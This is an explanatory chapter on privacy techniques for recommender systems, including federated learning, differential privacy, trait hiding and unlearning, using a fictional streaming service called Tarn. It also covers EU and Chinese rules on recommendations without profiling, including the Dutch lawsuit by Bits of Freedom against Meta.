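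## Protecting the data that is kept

After its cuts, Tarn still stores up to 100 recent titles for most of its million users and trains its recommender on 80,000 of those histories. Several technical tools can limit who learns anything from this data, but each protects it from different people.

According to He and colleagues, companies still rely mainly on access control, which lets only authorised staff open the data. This doesn't make recommendations less accurate, but an authorised employee can snoop, and a hacker can break into an employee's account. The other tools are meant to reduce what such people can find.

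### Recommending on the user's device

Tarn could keep histories out of its database by ranking films on each user's phone. It could train a collaborative filter on volunteers' histories and send every phone the list of numbers the filter learned for each film. Each phone would use its owner's history to calculate a similar list for them, then use the lists to score the films. With 20,000 films and 100 four-byte numbers per film, the download would be 8 megabytes.

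At 400 bytes per video, a billion short videos would take up 400 gigabytes, so a video app can't send everything to the phone. *Multi-Selection for Recommendation Systems* (2025) proposes a compromise. The phone adds noise to its request, the server returns several results, and the phone picks the best one using its owner's true preferences. Choosing from several results should recover some of the accuracy lost to the noise.

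On-device ranking protects people from a breach at Tarn only if Tarn doesn't store the same history elsewhere. Tarn's servers stream the films, so they could log every title a person plays, and Tarn would have to delete those logs or separate them from users' accounts. The phone also becomes a better target for anyone who can unlock it.

### Federated learning

Somebody still has to train the model. In federated learning, users' devices train it together and send the company only their changes to the model. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction-level Membership Inference Attack Against Federated Recommender Systems*, describe the usual process:

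1. The server picks a group of phones and sends them the current numbers for each item.
2. Each phone combines these with its owner's list of numbers, which never leaves the phone, and adjusts both to fit the owner's history.
3. The phone sends back the adjusted item numbers.
4. The server combines the updates from all the phones and starts another round.

The server never receives anyone's history, but it can infer a lot from the updates. A phone changes the numbers only for items it trained on. If it trained only on items its owner chose, an attacker can easily recover the whole history, as *Federated Hash Projected Latent Factor Learning* (2026) points out. When people give star ratings, the size of each change can also show whether they liked the item, according to *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (2025).

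Phones normally also train on some items their owners haven't chosen, which act as decoys. Yuan and colleagues tested whether a server could still find the real items when there were four decoys for each. The server followed all the rules and only analysed what each phone sent. The F1 scores below are, in this test, roughly the share of the server's guesses that were right.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Neural recommender | LightGCN |
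|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Steam (games) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Amazon (mobile phones) | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

People with fewer recorded interactions were easier to expose, so a short history is not necessarily a safe one.

Personal traits can leak too. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2022) inferred them from the updates that phones uploaded. *FedAU2* (2025) adds that hiding a trait in the list of numbers that represents a user isn't enough, because the uploaded updates can still reveal it.

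Some newer designs appear to leak less. *FedCRF* (2026) tested an attack in which someone intercepts the item numbers and tries to work out who interacted with what. The attack had very little success, but it was the only one tested, and the attacker watched without interfering.

A dishonest company could interfere, because it controls the items as well as the server. *RAIFLE* (Pham, Kulkarni and Houmansadr, 2025) shows that a server can alter the item features it sends to phones so that the resulting updates reveal more. An earlier version of the paper (2023) reports that under ideal conditions, including no privacy defence, the attack ranked a real interaction above a false one about 90% of the time or more.

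### Hiding each update in a total

Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of many updates. Suppose Ana's phone has to upload 3 and Ben's has to upload 5. The two phones share a secret random number, such as 40, which Ana's phone adds and Ben's subtracts. The server receives 43 and −35, which add up to 8, but it can't work out either original number.

A dishonest server can get around secure aggregation by filling the group with fake users whose updates are all zero, so that the total is one real person's update. Pham and colleagues found that manipulating the item features also weakens secure aggregation. Secure aggregation gives stronger protection when each phone also adds noise.

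Federated recommenders have had little use outside research. Pham and colleagues wrote in their 2025 conference slides that there was "no real-world deployment". *Beyond Centralization* (2026) describes a small field trial in early 2026, in which 22 people in six countries used a federated recommender with a catalogue of 8,807 titles for 53 days. The recommender combined secure aggregation with noise. The researchers report that no raw viewing data left people's devices, though they also logged interactions and stored interaction data on encrypted servers.

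He et al. note that even if the training process is perfectly private, an attacker may still be able to learn about the training data by querying the finished model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system outputs. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set of possible outputs *S*,

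P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. If δ is zero, adding or removing a record can make any output at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and about 20 times as likely when ε is 3.

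Differential privacy also limits membership inference. He and colleagues explain that, when δ is negligible, an attacker's rate of correct identifications can be at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, or about 2.7 times when ε = 1.

Tarn has to decide what counts as a record. If a record is a single viewing, the guarantee hides whether someone watched a particular film but may not hide a taste that shows up across fifty viewings. Protecting a person's whole history takes much more noise.

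Either the company or each person's phone can add the noise. In the central version, the company holds the true data, limits how much each record can change the model and adds noise during training. This protects people from anyone who studies the finished model, but not from the company. In the local version, each phone adds noise before sending anything, so the company never receives the true data. The formula must then hold for any two people's data, which usually makes the model less accurate than in the central version.

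### A worked example

Suppose Tarn wants to know what share of its users have watched a certain film and asks the phones of 10,000 randomly chosen users. Each phone reports truthfully with probability

*p* = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise reports the opposite. For ε = 1, *p* is 2.718/3.718 = 0.731. For ε = 3, it is 20.09/21.09 = 0.953. A truthful report is e^ε times as likely as a false one, which is exactly what differential privacy allows when δ is zero.

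If the true share is 30% and ε is 1, Tarn should expect 0.30 × 0.731 + 0.70 × 0.269 = 40.8% of the phones to report "yes". This is too high because many of the people who haven't watched the film produce a false "yes". Tarn knows how often that happens, so it can correct for it:

estimated share = (reported share − (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1) = (0.408 − 0.269) / 0.462 = 0.30

The correction is right on average, but the noise makes any one estimate less precise. With a reported share *y* from *n* phones, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is √(*y*(1 − *y*)/*n*) / (2*p* − 1).

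| | Truthful reports | Expected "yes" reports | Typical error in the estimated share | Chance that a person whose phone reports "yes" watched the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 3,000 | 0.46 percentage points | 100% |
| ε = 3 | 95.3% | 3,190 | 0.51 percentage points | 90% |
| ε = 1 | 73.1% | 4,076 | 1.06 percentage points | 54% |

Tarn asked only 10,000 people, so the estimate has some error even without noise. With ε = 1 the error more than doubles, but an estimate of 30% give or take a point is still useful, and nobody can conclude much from one person's report. With ε = 3 the estimate is almost as accurate as it would be without noise, but a "yes" is right nine times out of ten, so the person has little room to deny it.

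Viewing shares are harder to estimate for obscure films. If only 1% of users have watched a film, the typical error with ε = 1 is 0.96 percentage points, nearly as large as the share itself, compared with 0.10 points without noise. Privacy budgets also add up across films, so a phone that reports on 100 films with ε = 1 for each may use a total budget of 100.

### What noise costs a recommender

A recommender needs far more than one audience figure, so systems with local noise tend to use very large privacy budgets. Pham and colleagues report that practical values of ε are often "in the hundreds". With ε = 100, the formula would let one person's data make an output about 10^43 times as likely, so it guarantees almost no privacy. The noise may still stop particular attacks, but only testing can show whether it does.

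Yuan and colleagues added noise to the updates in their federated recommenders. A little noise barely hindered the attack, while enough noise to bring the attack close to random guessing also made the recommendations much worse. The neural recommender placed the right item in its top ten 44% to 67% less often, depending on the dataset, and LightGCN did so 13% to 26% less often.

They then tried limiting how far each phone could change the shared item numbers, which pushes more of the learning into the owner's private list. The limit reduced the attack's success to near chance in five of six tests, and its effect on recommendations ranged from a 7% improvement to a 21% loss. The method has no mathematical guarantee, and they tested it against their own attack, which Pham and colleagues consider weak.

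Noise may also affect some users more than others. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) compared noise added during training with noise added to each user's data beforehand, across four kinds of recommender and users with niche, mainstream and varied tastes. It identifies good compromises between privacy and fairness, especially at moderate values of ε. The loss of quality has so far kept many practitioners from adopting differentially private training, according to He and colleagues.

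### On-device recommendations in Firefox

The web browser Firefox combines several of these tools to recommend news stories. According to Mozilla's help page *Control Firefox New Tab personalization*, Firefox learns a person's interests on their device from how they use the stories on its New Tab page, not from their other browsing. It sends Mozilla, its maker, only a coarse summary with added noise.

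Firefox sends this summary using Oblivious HTTP, which passes encrypted requests through a relay. The relay receives the user's IP address but can't read the request, while Mozilla can read the request but doesn't receive the address. The protection depends on the two not sharing this information with each other.

Firefox adds noise in much the same way as the example above. Its source code, published on Searchfox, turns each interest level into a string of digits with a single 1 marking the level, then flips digits at random. Mozilla (2025) recorded a test in June 2025 whose output included the strings "0110" and "000". Before any digits are flipped, a string has exactly one 1, so both must contain noise.

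Mozilla (2025) said in a privacy notice effective December 2025 that it was using on-device processing and Oblivious HTTP for recommendations in some regions. It later marked the main development ticket, *newtab Inferred personalization*, as completed in Firefox 150. People can turn the feature off.

Firefox is good evidence that a widely used product can personalise content without a central record of what each person reads. It is weaker evidence for Tarn, because a rough summary of someone's favourite news topics may be enough to choose stories but not to choose among 20,000 films. Mozilla promises a mathematical guarantee on its help page but doesn't give a value for ε, which readers need to judge how strong the guarantee is.

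### Hiding a trait during training

Other methods aim to stop people from guessing a particular trait of a user. In *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) presented an early system, GERAI, which adds noise to users' details, such as age and occupation, and to the function that the recommender minimises during training. They designed it to protect users from outsiders and assumed that the recommender itself could be trusted.

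RAID, a 2025 defence by Feng and colleagues, alters the list of numbers that a recommender learns for each user. It first trains the recommender normally, then continues training for accuracy while moving each group's lists towards a common pattern. Once men's and women's lists, for example, have the same distribution, a classifier can't use them to tell the two groups apart. RAID moves larger groups less to preserve accuracy, and keeps the common pattern spread out so that users' lists don't all become the same.

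They tested RAID on three kinds of recommender. The ranges below show how often an attacker guessed correctly, averaged across the groups.

| Dataset and trait | Chance | Without RAID | With RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, gender | 50% | 70–75% | 50% |
| MovieLens, age in three groups | 33% | 57–62% | 33–38% |
| Last.fm (music), gender | 50% | 71–73% | 49–64% |
| Last.fm, age in three groups | 33% | 54–58% | 33–48% |

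Across all the datasets tested, RAID reduced NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, by an average of 6.01%. Adding noise to the finished model reduced it by 59.44% and often protected people less. In one MovieLens test, the noise removed most of the recommendation quality, but the attacker still guessed users' gender correctly 73% of the time.

The 6% average slightly understates how much accuracy was lost where RAID worked best. Hiding gender completely on MovieLens reduced NDCG in the top ten by 12% to 13%. On Last.fm, accuracy hardly changed, but the attacker still did clearly better than chance in half of the tests.

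An older approach trains the recommender against a simulated attacker, but this can backfire. In one Last.fm test, it raised the real attacker's success at guessing gender from 72% to 98%.

RAID is designed for attackers who don't have the original viewing data. A thief who copies Tarn's watch histories could ignore the learned numbers and guess people's gender from the films. RAID also hides only the traits that the builders choose, and training it requires data on those traits. Feng and colleagues left out users whose traits were unknown. Tarn no longer asks for gender at sign-up, and its volunteers gave theirs only for fairness checks, so it might have to collect more personal data to use RAID.

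### Removing a person from a trained model

When someone deletes their history, a model trained on it may still reflect that data. Machine unlearning means removing this influence. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the deleted data.

Tarn could do this every month with its 80,000 viewing histories, so that nobody's data would influence the model for much more than a month after being deleted. Updating the old model with new data, as LinkedIn's engineers do each day, would not be enough, because it doesn't reliably remove what the model learned from the deleted data.

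Retraining a very large model for every request would take a lot of computing power. Tarn could instead divide the histories into ten groups, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions. When someone leaves, Tarn would retrain only the model for their group, on about 8,000 histories. But each model would learn from fewer people, so the recommendations might get worse. Another method, called FRU, lets people withdraw their interactions from a federated model.

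Current unlearning methods remove everything about a user, which He and colleagues criticise because that person may object to only a few sensitive records. They favour removing individual interactions instead.

Unlearning doesn't affect copies of the data or the old model that someone has already taken. If a former user comes back and watches a few films, Tarn can still predict their tastes from those of similar people.

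### Whether protection can replace collecting less

Supporters of these tools think companies can offer useful personalisation while exposing people to less risk. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) describes technology that lets companies meet their goals without compromising privacy, and argues against treating privacy and business as a "zero-sum game". Firefox is some evidence for this, because Mozilla can recommend stories there without storing a list of what each reader clicked.

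Critics reply that the profiling continues. A phone that predicts which films its owner will finish is profiling that person just as a server would, and Tarn can still design the phone's recommendations to maximise viewing hours. On-device processing can also serve commercial purposes. According to Mozilla's December 2025 notice, when people allow sponsored content, Firefox shows them advertisements based on the stories on the page and may process their responses on the device.

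Some Firefox users raised a related objection when Mozilla tested a private way for advertisers to measure their results. They did not want their browser to help advertisers at all. Mozilla's *A New Way for Advertising* acknowledges that the test surprised some users and concludes that Mozilla needed to communicate better. Better communication would help people who were only surprised, but it would not address this objection.

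Critics also fear that a privacy guarantee will make it easier to justify collecting more data, and work by Zhang and colleagues gives this fear some support. They suggest that protecting data before it is shared can make users more willing to share sensitive details, and they designed their recommender, GERAI, to use those details for better recommendations. This shows that some researchers see more sharing as a benefit, but not that users actually shared more.

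The critics' case is weakest against on-device ranking, which can remove the need for a central history. It is stronger against central differential privacy and RAID, because the company has to collect the data before it can protect it. The company can't use any of these tools to show that its purpose is legitimate or that the recommender needs a particular record.

Tarn's builders can avoid the trap by deciding whether they need the data before they discuss how to protect it. If an engineer again proposes collecting location, this time with added noise, the answer is still no, because none of Tarn's three purposes needs location. How they protect the histories that Tarn does need depends on whom they want to keep out.

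| Protection | Whom it protects against | Who may still learn something |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Unauthorised employees and outsiders | Authorised staff, and hackers who take over their accounts |
| Recommendation on the device | Tarn's staff and anyone who copies its database, if Tarn keeps no other viewing log | Anyone who can unlock the device |
| Federated learning alone | A thief looking for a central store of histories | Tarn, by analysing updates, and anyone who attacks the finished model |
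| Federated learning with secure aggregation | A curious server that follows the rules | A dishonest server that alters items or invents users, and anyone who attacks the finished model |
| Local differential privacy | Tarn and anyone who obtains the reports, if ε is small | All of them, if ε is large |
| Central differential privacy | People who study the finished model, if ε is small | Tarn, and a thief who copies the original data |
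| Trait-hiding training such as RAID | Someone who obtains users' learned numbers and tries to guess the chosen trait | Tarn, anyone with the watch histories, and anyone guessing a different trait |
| Unlearning | Someone who attacks the model after the removal | Anyone who already has the data or the old model |

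## Offering recommendations without profiling

Even with all these protections, Tarn would still be profiling its viewers, which means automatically using their data to predict things about them, such as their interests. Some people don't want to be profiled at all. A service can still recommend films to them, and EU law requires the largest platforms to offer an option for recommendations without profiling.

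### What a feed can use instead

A feed without profiling can order items by time, by overall popularity, by topics a person has chosen or by their current search. In its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) gives the example of an online shop that shows every visitor its bestsellers first. This ordering requires no personal data about the visitor.

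Other feeds need some personal data but still avoid profiling. A social network has to store the list of accounts someone follows to show them the newest posts from those accounts, but it is only carrying out that person's instructions. If it used the same list to guess that the person likes cycling and moved cycling posts up the feed, it would be profiling. The last column below gives similar examples.

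| How the feed orders items | What it needs to know about the person | Main weakness | When it would probably become profiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | Nothing, or which accounts they follow | Frequent posters crowd out everyone else | The service moves up posts it expects the person to click |
| Overall popularity | Nothing | Minority tastes disappear | The service picks a list to suit the person's guessed age or income |
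| Chosen topics | The topics they picked | People have to choose topics and update them | The service adds topics based on what they watched |
| Current search, or the item on screen | That request, until the service has answered it | It doesn't help people who have no idea what they want | The service uses past searches to guess what they mean |

### Building an alternative worth using

A company that earns more from its profiled feed has little reason to make its unprofiled feed good. A single popularity ranking is a poor substitute for personalized recommendations, as the collapse in homepage sales at Alibaba showed.

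Tarn's home screen could have one row of new titles and others for topics the viewer has picked. On each film's page, Tarn could list films with similar descriptions, without using the viewer's history. Viewers could also choose a language, so the 20,000 who watch mainly in Estonian would see popular Estonian titles.

The popularity row also needs some care. Suppose Tarn ranks films by the share of viewers who finish them. Ten people have started film A and nine finished it, while 5,000 have started film B and 4,000 finished it. Film A would rank first, with 90% against 80%, on the evidence of ten people. Tarn can correct for this by adding 100 imaginary viewers to each film, who finish it at the average rate for the whole catalogue, say 60%:

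- Film A: (9 + 60) / (10 + 100) = 63%
- Film B: (4,000 + 60) / (5,000 + 100) = 80%

Film B now ranks first until more people have tried film A. Tarn could also reserve one place in each row for a randomly chosen film that few people have seen, which would help small film-makers find an audience. Tarn can calculate the totals from viewers who have left profiling on.

Tarn should judge this home screen by the same measures it uses for the profiled one: how long people take to choose a film, how many films they finish and how many people cancel.

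### DSA Articles 27 and 38

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms, such as social networks, video-sharing sites and online marketplaces. It defines them as services that store information for their users and make it available to the public.

Article 27 applies to all online platforms except those run by the smallest companies. Platforms must explain in their terms of service, in plain language, the main factors that determine what their recommender shows and in what order. They don't have to offer more than one version of the recommender, but if they do, users must be able to switch between versions at any time, using a control they can easily reach from the feed.

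Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". These services must offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommenders. A social network with a main feed and a separate feed of short videos therefore needs such an option for each feed.

Tarn probably falls outside both articles. It shows licensed films rather than user uploads, so it doesn't seem to fit the definition of an online platform, and it has only a million users. But the GDPR still applies to its profiling, and the Board bases most of its advice on that law.

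### The Board's guidelines

The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) on 17 September 2026. Under the guidelines, platforms should present the options with and without profiling equally, avoid nudging people towards profiling and honour their choice. While the option without profiling is active, the platform should not continue to collect and process personal data to profile the user.

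Guidelines tell companies how national regulators are likely to apply the GDPR, but they are not law, and a court can disagree. The Board wrote in the draft that interpreting the DSA is up to the authorities that enforce it and the EU courts.

Under the most demanding sentence in the September 2025 draft, very large platforms could use profiling in a recommender only after the user had chosen that option. The summary of the final version doesn't mention this requirement, but neither did the summary of the draft, so the omission isn't evidence that the EDPB changed its mind. In its account of the public consultation, the EDPB (2026) lists several changes to the part on recommenders. Removing the requirement is not among them, though the EDPB doesn't say the list is complete.

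Some of the changes it does list are stricter on platforms, and others are more lenient. The Board added advice on whether a platform should keep to the unprofiled option until the user actively changes it, and called in its final summary for platforms to honour users' choices. It also acknowledged that not all recommenders pose risks. The draft had allowed platforms to use a record of someone's choice of feed only to comply with the DSA, but the final version also permits other uses that have their own legal basis.

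The Board barely changed its position on automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions a company makes entirely by computer that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The draft stated that it "cannot be excluded" that a recommender makes such decisions, and gave housing and job offers as examples. The final summary keeps that phrase and the most important condition, that the recommendations can have serious consequences.

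Users may not expect that a platform could still profile them for advertising while they use the unprofiled feed, if it has a separate legal basis for doing so. This is possible because the draft's ban on collection covers only profiling "for the purposes of future recommendations", and the Board's account of the final version contains a similar limit.

### Meta's objections

The Board received 33 replies to its draft, 18 of them from companies and business associations. Meta raised the most detailed objections to the part on recommenders.

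Meta argues that neither the DSA nor the GDPR forbids a platform from collecting data for profiling while the unprofiled option is active. It adds that the DSA requires an accessible option but neither specifies when a platform must present it nor requires people to opt in to profiling. In Meta's view, the Board is using guidelines to create new law.

Meta is right about the text of the DSA. Article 38 is only 57 words long, as EU DisinfoLab's *David vs Goliath in the DSA era* points out, and it doesn't cover equal presentation, prior choice or data collection. But the Board relies on the GDPR's rules on data minimisation and on privacy-friendly design and default settings, so Article 38 alone doesn't decide the question.

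The Board's case is strongest on data collection. When someone has turned profiling off, the company doesn't currently need a profile to choose their recommendations. It might claim a legitimate interest in collecting data in case they turn profiling back on. However, the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, adopted on 10 November, require such an interest to be "present and effective" and companies to consider what people reasonably expect. Someone who has chosen a feed without profiling is unlikely to expect the company to keep building their profile.

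The case for requiring platforms to ask people before profiling them is weaker. Companies that rely on legitimate interests don't have to ask first, and the EDPB writes that this legal basis should not be treated as a "last resort". A platform that passed all the tests for it could argue that the GDPR allows profiling from the first visit, as long as people can object. The EDPB could answer that the default should be the option that uses less data, since the platform has to offer it anyway. It could also cite the EU court's 2023 remark that personalised content does not appear necessary for a social network. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

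If a platform stops collecting data each time people leave the profiled feed, that feed could be worse when they return, because the platform will have less data about them. Meta writes that people are used to moving between algorithmic, chronological and close-friends feeds, and don't expect using one to make another worse.

The effect of switching to a feed without profiling depends on how long a person stays away from the personalized one. Meta's PRISM system used events from the past 30 days. If a person's activity is spread evenly, a day away removes about a thirtieth of that history. On the curve that Wu and colleagues fitted, the remaining events would still provide about 98% of the improvement that the full history gives. The real loss may be somewhat larger because the missing events would be recent. After a month away, that part of the system would have no events left to use.

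So the objection is weak for people who switch for an evening and strong for those who leave for weeks. But a platform could warn people about this when they switch, and ask them to pick a few favourites when they come back, as it would with new users. It could also ask whether they want it to keep recording in the meantime, and some might well say yes.

**Technical difficulty.** Meta describes "substantial technical hurdles" in stopping collection immediately, particularly when someone switches several times in one session.

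Platforms can easily label each event with the feed that produced it, much as the WatchLens research platform records which ranking policy chose each video. The recommender can then ignore events from the unprofiled feed. It is harder to keep those events out of every other profile, because the platform can't discard them all. If someone likes a friend's photo in the chronological feed, the platform has to store the like so that the friend can see it. Every system that builds a profile must then use the label to exclude these events, including systems that update within seconds. This extra work is a good reason to give companies time to make the change, but not to exempt them from it.

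Meta also objects that equal presentation would turn personalised social networks into "generic information services". This seems exaggerated, since anyone who wants the personalised feed could choose it on the same screen, and a chronological feed of friends' posts is still social.

Meta's complaint about Article 22 is fairer, because the Board gave companies few criteria for telling which recommenders are covered. Ecommerce Europe, which represents online retailers, also asked for more nuanced criteria. But Meta overstates the draft when it writes that the Board implied any recommender could be covered.

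### EDRi's case for prior choice

In its *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, welcomed the sentence on prior choice and the ban on further collection. It argued that the rule on prior choice strengthens people's choice and consent, and called both points crucial to protecting users' rights.

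The practical argument for prior choice is that many people never change a default setting. Suppose that only 5% of a platform's users would ever look for the switch. The company's default then decides whether the other 95% are profiled, whatever they would have preferred. Asking everyone on first use avoids this, provided that the screen is fair, but it gives new users one more question to answer, and some will press whichever button dismisses it fastest.

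EDRi also criticised the Board for repeating the industry's claims about why recommenders are so common. The draft described them as helping people find information and showing them what is most likely to interest them. EDRi considers these assumptions "very likely incorrect" and wanted the Board at least to mention other motives, such as maximising screen time and selling more expensive products. It also asked the Board to assess whether large-scale personalisation without consent is compatible with the GDPR at all.

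The criticism of the one-sided account is justified, because companies judge their recommenders largely by engagement and a description that mentions only usefulness leaves this out. But EDRi goes too far in doubting that recommenders are useful, since the Alibaba customers who lost personalised recommendations had to search harder. A recommender can help people find things and also keep them watching longer than they would like.

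### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta under some of these rules. Facebook and Instagram already had a feed without profiling, but people had trouble finding it. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them, according to Kienhuis Legal's *National application of the DSA in dispute against Meta*. Before a national election, Bits of Freedom argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they are seeing and why.

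On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken Article 27 because the setting was not directly and easily accessible in several places, including the Android app, Instagram's Reels section and Facebook's homepage, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The court also treated the automatic return to the profiled feed as a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people's choices. It gave Meta two weeks to change the apps.

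Meta replied that this was impossible and won a postponement from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (EDRi, *Judge grants Meta limited postponement in Bits of Freedom lawsuit*, 2025). Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026 (DSA Observatory, *Ineffective by design*, 2026), after the election.

On 10 March 2026, the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling. It also raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million because it considered the original limit "an insufficient incentive for compliance", according to MLex's *Meta faces higher penalty cap in Dutch ruling over non-profiled feeds* (2026).

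Checking whether Meta had obeyed was hard. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (August 2026) describes months of repeated testing. Meta introduced the changes in phases, and two months after many users had received them, at least 4% still had the old screens. Meta was also showing different versions to different people to see which worked best. A tester who found the switch missing couldn't tell whether it was a bug, an experiment or a breach of the order.

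Zenger concluded that Meta now appears to comply with all the court's orders. Meta has taken the case to the highest Dutch court, and the two sides are still discussing whether Meta made all the changes on time.

The case is good evidence that a court can enforce the DSA at the request of a small organisation, but the rulings came from urgent proceedings for preliminary relief and have so far benefited only users in the Netherlands. The orders Zenger describes cover where the switch appears and how long the choice lasts. They don't cover what Meta records while profiling is off, so the courts have not tested the Board's position on that.

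### China's rule and an EU proposal for minors

China has had a broader rule since March 2022. Article 17 of its provisions on algorithmic recommendation requires companies to give people either an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendations off. If someone switches them off, the company must stop immediately. Companies must also let people select or delete the labels about them that the recommender uses.

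Article 38 of the DSA applies only to very large platforms, but this rule also covers smaller ones, so a service of Tarn's size would have to comply. The control over labels is also useful for people who want personalised recommendations without one particular guess about them. The Tarn viewer who plays cartoons for her niece could delete "has young children" and keep everything else. But Article 17 doesn't require companies to ask people before profiling them, and an order to stop recommending doesn't oblige a company to stop collecting data.

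A proposed EU law would go further for minors by requiring recommenders to stop using implicit engagement signals, such as viewing time and clicks (Rijo, 2026, *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*). The European Parliament has yet to decide on it. Dropping these signals would not end profiling, since a recommender could still predict a child's interests from ratings, but it would limit the recommender to information children provide deliberately.

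### How to judge an unprofiled option

An auditor, a journalist or a careful user can check most of the following without the company's help. As the Dutch case showed, these checks need several testers with different accounts and devices, because a company may show them different screens.

| Question | How to check | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company present both options equally? | Open a new account | Two buttons of the same size, neutral wording and nothing selected in advance |
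| How many steps does it take to find the switch? | Count the taps from each feed, in every app and on the website | One or two taps, starting from the feed itself |
| Does the choice persist? | Read messages, close the app, restart the phone and return a week later | The same feed until the user changes it |
| What does the company still log, and why? | Use the unprofiled feed for a week, then request a copy of the data | A stated purpose for each item, and no new guesses about interests |
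| Is the feed any good? | Look for something to watch on both feeds | A similar chance of finding something within a few minutes |
| How many people use it? | Ask the company | The share of active users, and how many of them switch back |

The question about logging is the hardest to answer from outside, because the copy may be incomplete. At Tarn, the file for someone with profiling off should still show where they stopped in a half-watched film, but no new entry in the history that the recommender uses.

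Usage figures are scarce. Zenger's account doesn't include the number of Dutch users who have chosen the unprofiled feed. In its reply to the Board, Meta describes people as accustomed to switching between feeds but also gives no figure. Meta could presumably count the users who choose the unprofiled feed, and regulators could ask it to do so.

However, a single percentage would be easy to misread. If 2% of users choose the unprofiled feed, the other 98% may prefer personalised recommendations, dislike this particular alternative or not know that it exists. If a platform asked a random group of new users to choose between the two feeds, displayed equally prominently, and 30% chose the one without profiling, the 2% would mostly reflect where the company had put the switch. If half of that 30% returned to the profiled feed within a week, the unprofiled feed would probably need improving.
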